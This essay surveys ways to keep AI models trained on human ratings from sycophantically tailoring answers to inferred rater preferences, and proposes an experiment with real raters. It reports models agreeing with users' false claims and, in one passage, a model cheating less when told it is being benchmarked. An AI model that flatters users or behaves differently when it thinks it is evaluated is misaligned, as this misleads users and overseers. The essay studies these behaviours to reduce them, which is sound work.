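In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used cues such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong. With the first version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the suggested answer 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, and the open model Gemma 3 27B did so 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%. The second version worked about equally well on sycophancy. The recorded answers have to come from the model itself. When the researchers used old answers from GPT-3.5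 instead, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

To apply this to raters, a company could paraphrase a rater's message neutrally, record the model's answer to the paraphrase, and train it to answer the original in the same way. The model would still get practice with real people's writing. But Irpan and colleagues tested only prompts that stated a wrong answer. They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant details may learn to ignore relevant ones too.

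The method also copies whatever the model does with the clean prompt, good or bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made open models sycophantic and then applied consistency training. Sycophancy rose by 18.8 percentage points with the activation version and by 10.0 with the other, though the second increase could be due to chance. When they compared Llama models with and without earlier chat training, the methods had almost no net effect on those that had it. If a model takes neutral prose as a sign that the rater is, say, an educated American, it might learn to answer everybody as if they were one. That would remove the tailoring without improving the answers.

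### Leaving the text alone

Other measures accept that the model may infer something about the author and try to make the inference useless.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author rates the answer | The link between clues in the prompt and the rater's taste | Tastes that most raters share |
| Several people rate each answer | Most of one rater's influence on the score | Tastes that most raters share |
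| A separate check of the facts | The reward for agreeing with a false claim | Tone, omissions and questions without a right answer |
| The same question in several people's styles | Nothing by itself, but it exposes differences that training can penalize | Answers that are equally bad for everyone |

The first measure goes furthest, as long as the new rater doesn't try to judge as the author would.

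Existing ratings suggest that a rater's personal stake can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters in three public datasets preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, the difference was 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, 3.4 in Anthropic's 2022 data from paid workers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Over all claims, though, the workers in Anthropic's data favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena users did (10.6 points to 8.6). The comparison also doesn't test the effect of having someone other than the user rate the answers, because the paid raters wrote many of their own prompts, and the datasets differ in their questions, answers and instructions.

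Using several raters can be enough even if the author is one of them. Suppose the author and two other people from the same pool vote, and the majority decides. An author who wants agreement needs at least one ally, which happens 51% of the time, and an author who wants correction is outvoted 9% of the time. When the original 80% cue points to agreement, 63% of authors want it, so the agreeing answer wins

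0.63 × 0.51 + 0.37 × 0.09 ≈ 36% of the votes.

Correcting everybody is again the best policy, though the loss in ratings is three times as large. The calculation assumes that the other two raters are a fair sample of the pool. Two colleagues who share the author's politics would help little on a political question.

Another way to reduce the incentive to tailor answers is to reward accuracy through independent fact-checking. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five parts, including one for factual correctness and one for resisting pressure. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on an outside test in which the prompt suggests an answer. But the combined result doesn't show how much the fact-checking contributed. Models also give in more often on some subjects than others. In *Why LLMs Give In*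 (2026), they gave in to users on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors but on no more than 5.5% in other medical categories. Grounding the answers in evidence narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

A rubric can reward agreement even if a company hands the rating to a language model, which has no personal stake in the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model with a judge that used these rubrics. The copies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values.

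For the last measure in the table, *Position* (2026) provides a definition. It treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that

f(g(x)) = f(x)

should hold but doesn't, where x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's answer and g changes the preferences that the prompt reveals without changing the question. *SyPS* (2026) offers a practical template, with eight versions of each situation that differ in cues such as confidence, hedging or emotional pressure. To look for tailoring to inferred traits, researchers would replace those added lines with different people's ways of asking the same thing, such as whether a proof is valid.

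### What rewriting costs

A model trained only on paraphrased prompts gets no practice with the misspelled, rambling or half-finished messages that people send. Models already tend to give less detailed answers to people whose written English is weak, and training on polished versions of their messages could make this worse. Keeping some originals in the training data would help, but it would also bring back some of the clues about the rater.

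The second drawback is lost context. System 2 Attention removed correct hints along with wrong ones, so Llama 2 no longer benefited when the user had suggested the right answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar trade-off inside open models, where removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy greatly reduced it but also made the models respond less to corrections from reliable sources. A rewriter edits the text rather than the weights, but it too has to distinguish opinion from evidence. If someone writes, "I think it's her appendix, the pain has moved to the lower right," the rewriter can safely drop the diagnosis but has to keep the location of the pain.

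Rewording can also change what a person seems to be asking for, which Dubois and colleagues warn about in sensitive areas such as mental health. If "I'm convinced my marriage is over" becomes "Is the marriage over?", the model may give a verdict to someone who wanted to talk.

The third cost is that the paraphraser's style can itself suggest that a conversation is being rated, even as it hides clues about the rater. Suppose a company rates 1% of its conversations and rewrites all of those, and one in 1,000 of the others happens to read the same way. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 rated ones and 99 unrated ones have that style, so a model that treats it as a sign of rating is right 91% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when an opening line announced a benchmark, so knowing that it is being rated may affect a model's behaviour more than knowing the rater's age or nationality.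 Rewriting half of the unrated conversations as well would reduce the 91% to about 2%, but those users would then lose context too.

### An experiment with real raters

The rewording experiments tested finished models, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's ratings without training a model on them. An experiment that combined the two could settle whether hiding raters prevents tailoring:

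1. Researchers recruit perhaps 2,000 people and use a quiz to find mistaken beliefs that each of them holds. The participants ask a chatbot about those subjects in their own words.
2. Another model paraphrases their messages. The chatbot writes one correcting and one agreeing answer to each paraphrase, so that neither answer echoes the participant's style, and the participants pick the one they prefer.
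3. The researchers train two copies of the same model on these choices. One copy, along with its reward model, gets the original messages, and the other gets the paraphrases.
4. Another 500 people, who took no part in the training, each put the same 20 questions to both copies in their own words. Every question contains the same mistaken claim for everyone. A separate set of comparisons shows which of these people prefer agreement.

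The result for each copy is

tailoring gap = agreement rate with people who prefer agreement − agreement rate with people who prefer correction

If 150 of the 500 prefer agreement and a copy agrees about a fifth of the time, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 percentage points, or somewhat more because messages from the same person resemble each other. A five-point difference between the copies would be easy to detect. The researchers would still have to repeat both training runs a few times, since two runs on identical data can produce different models.

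These are three invented results and what each would mean:

| Gap after training on originals | Gap after training on paraphrases | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 2 points | Hiding the raters prevents most of the tailoring |
| 12 points | 11 points | Enough clues survive, or the model tailored its answers before this training |
| 2 points | 2 points | These ratings teach hardly any tailoring, so there is little to prevent |

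Measuring the gap before training would separate the two explanations in the second row. Giving both copies paraphrased versions of the test questions would show whether rewriting at the time of answering narrows the gap without any change to the training. The researchers should also compare how accurate and useful the two copies are on unedited messages, because a small gap isn't worth having if the answers get worse for everyone.

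A third training run would be worth the money. It would use the original messages but take the ratings from people who hadn't written them. If its gap were as small as the paraphrased run's, a company could prevent the tailoring by reassigning its raters instead of rewriting the messages.
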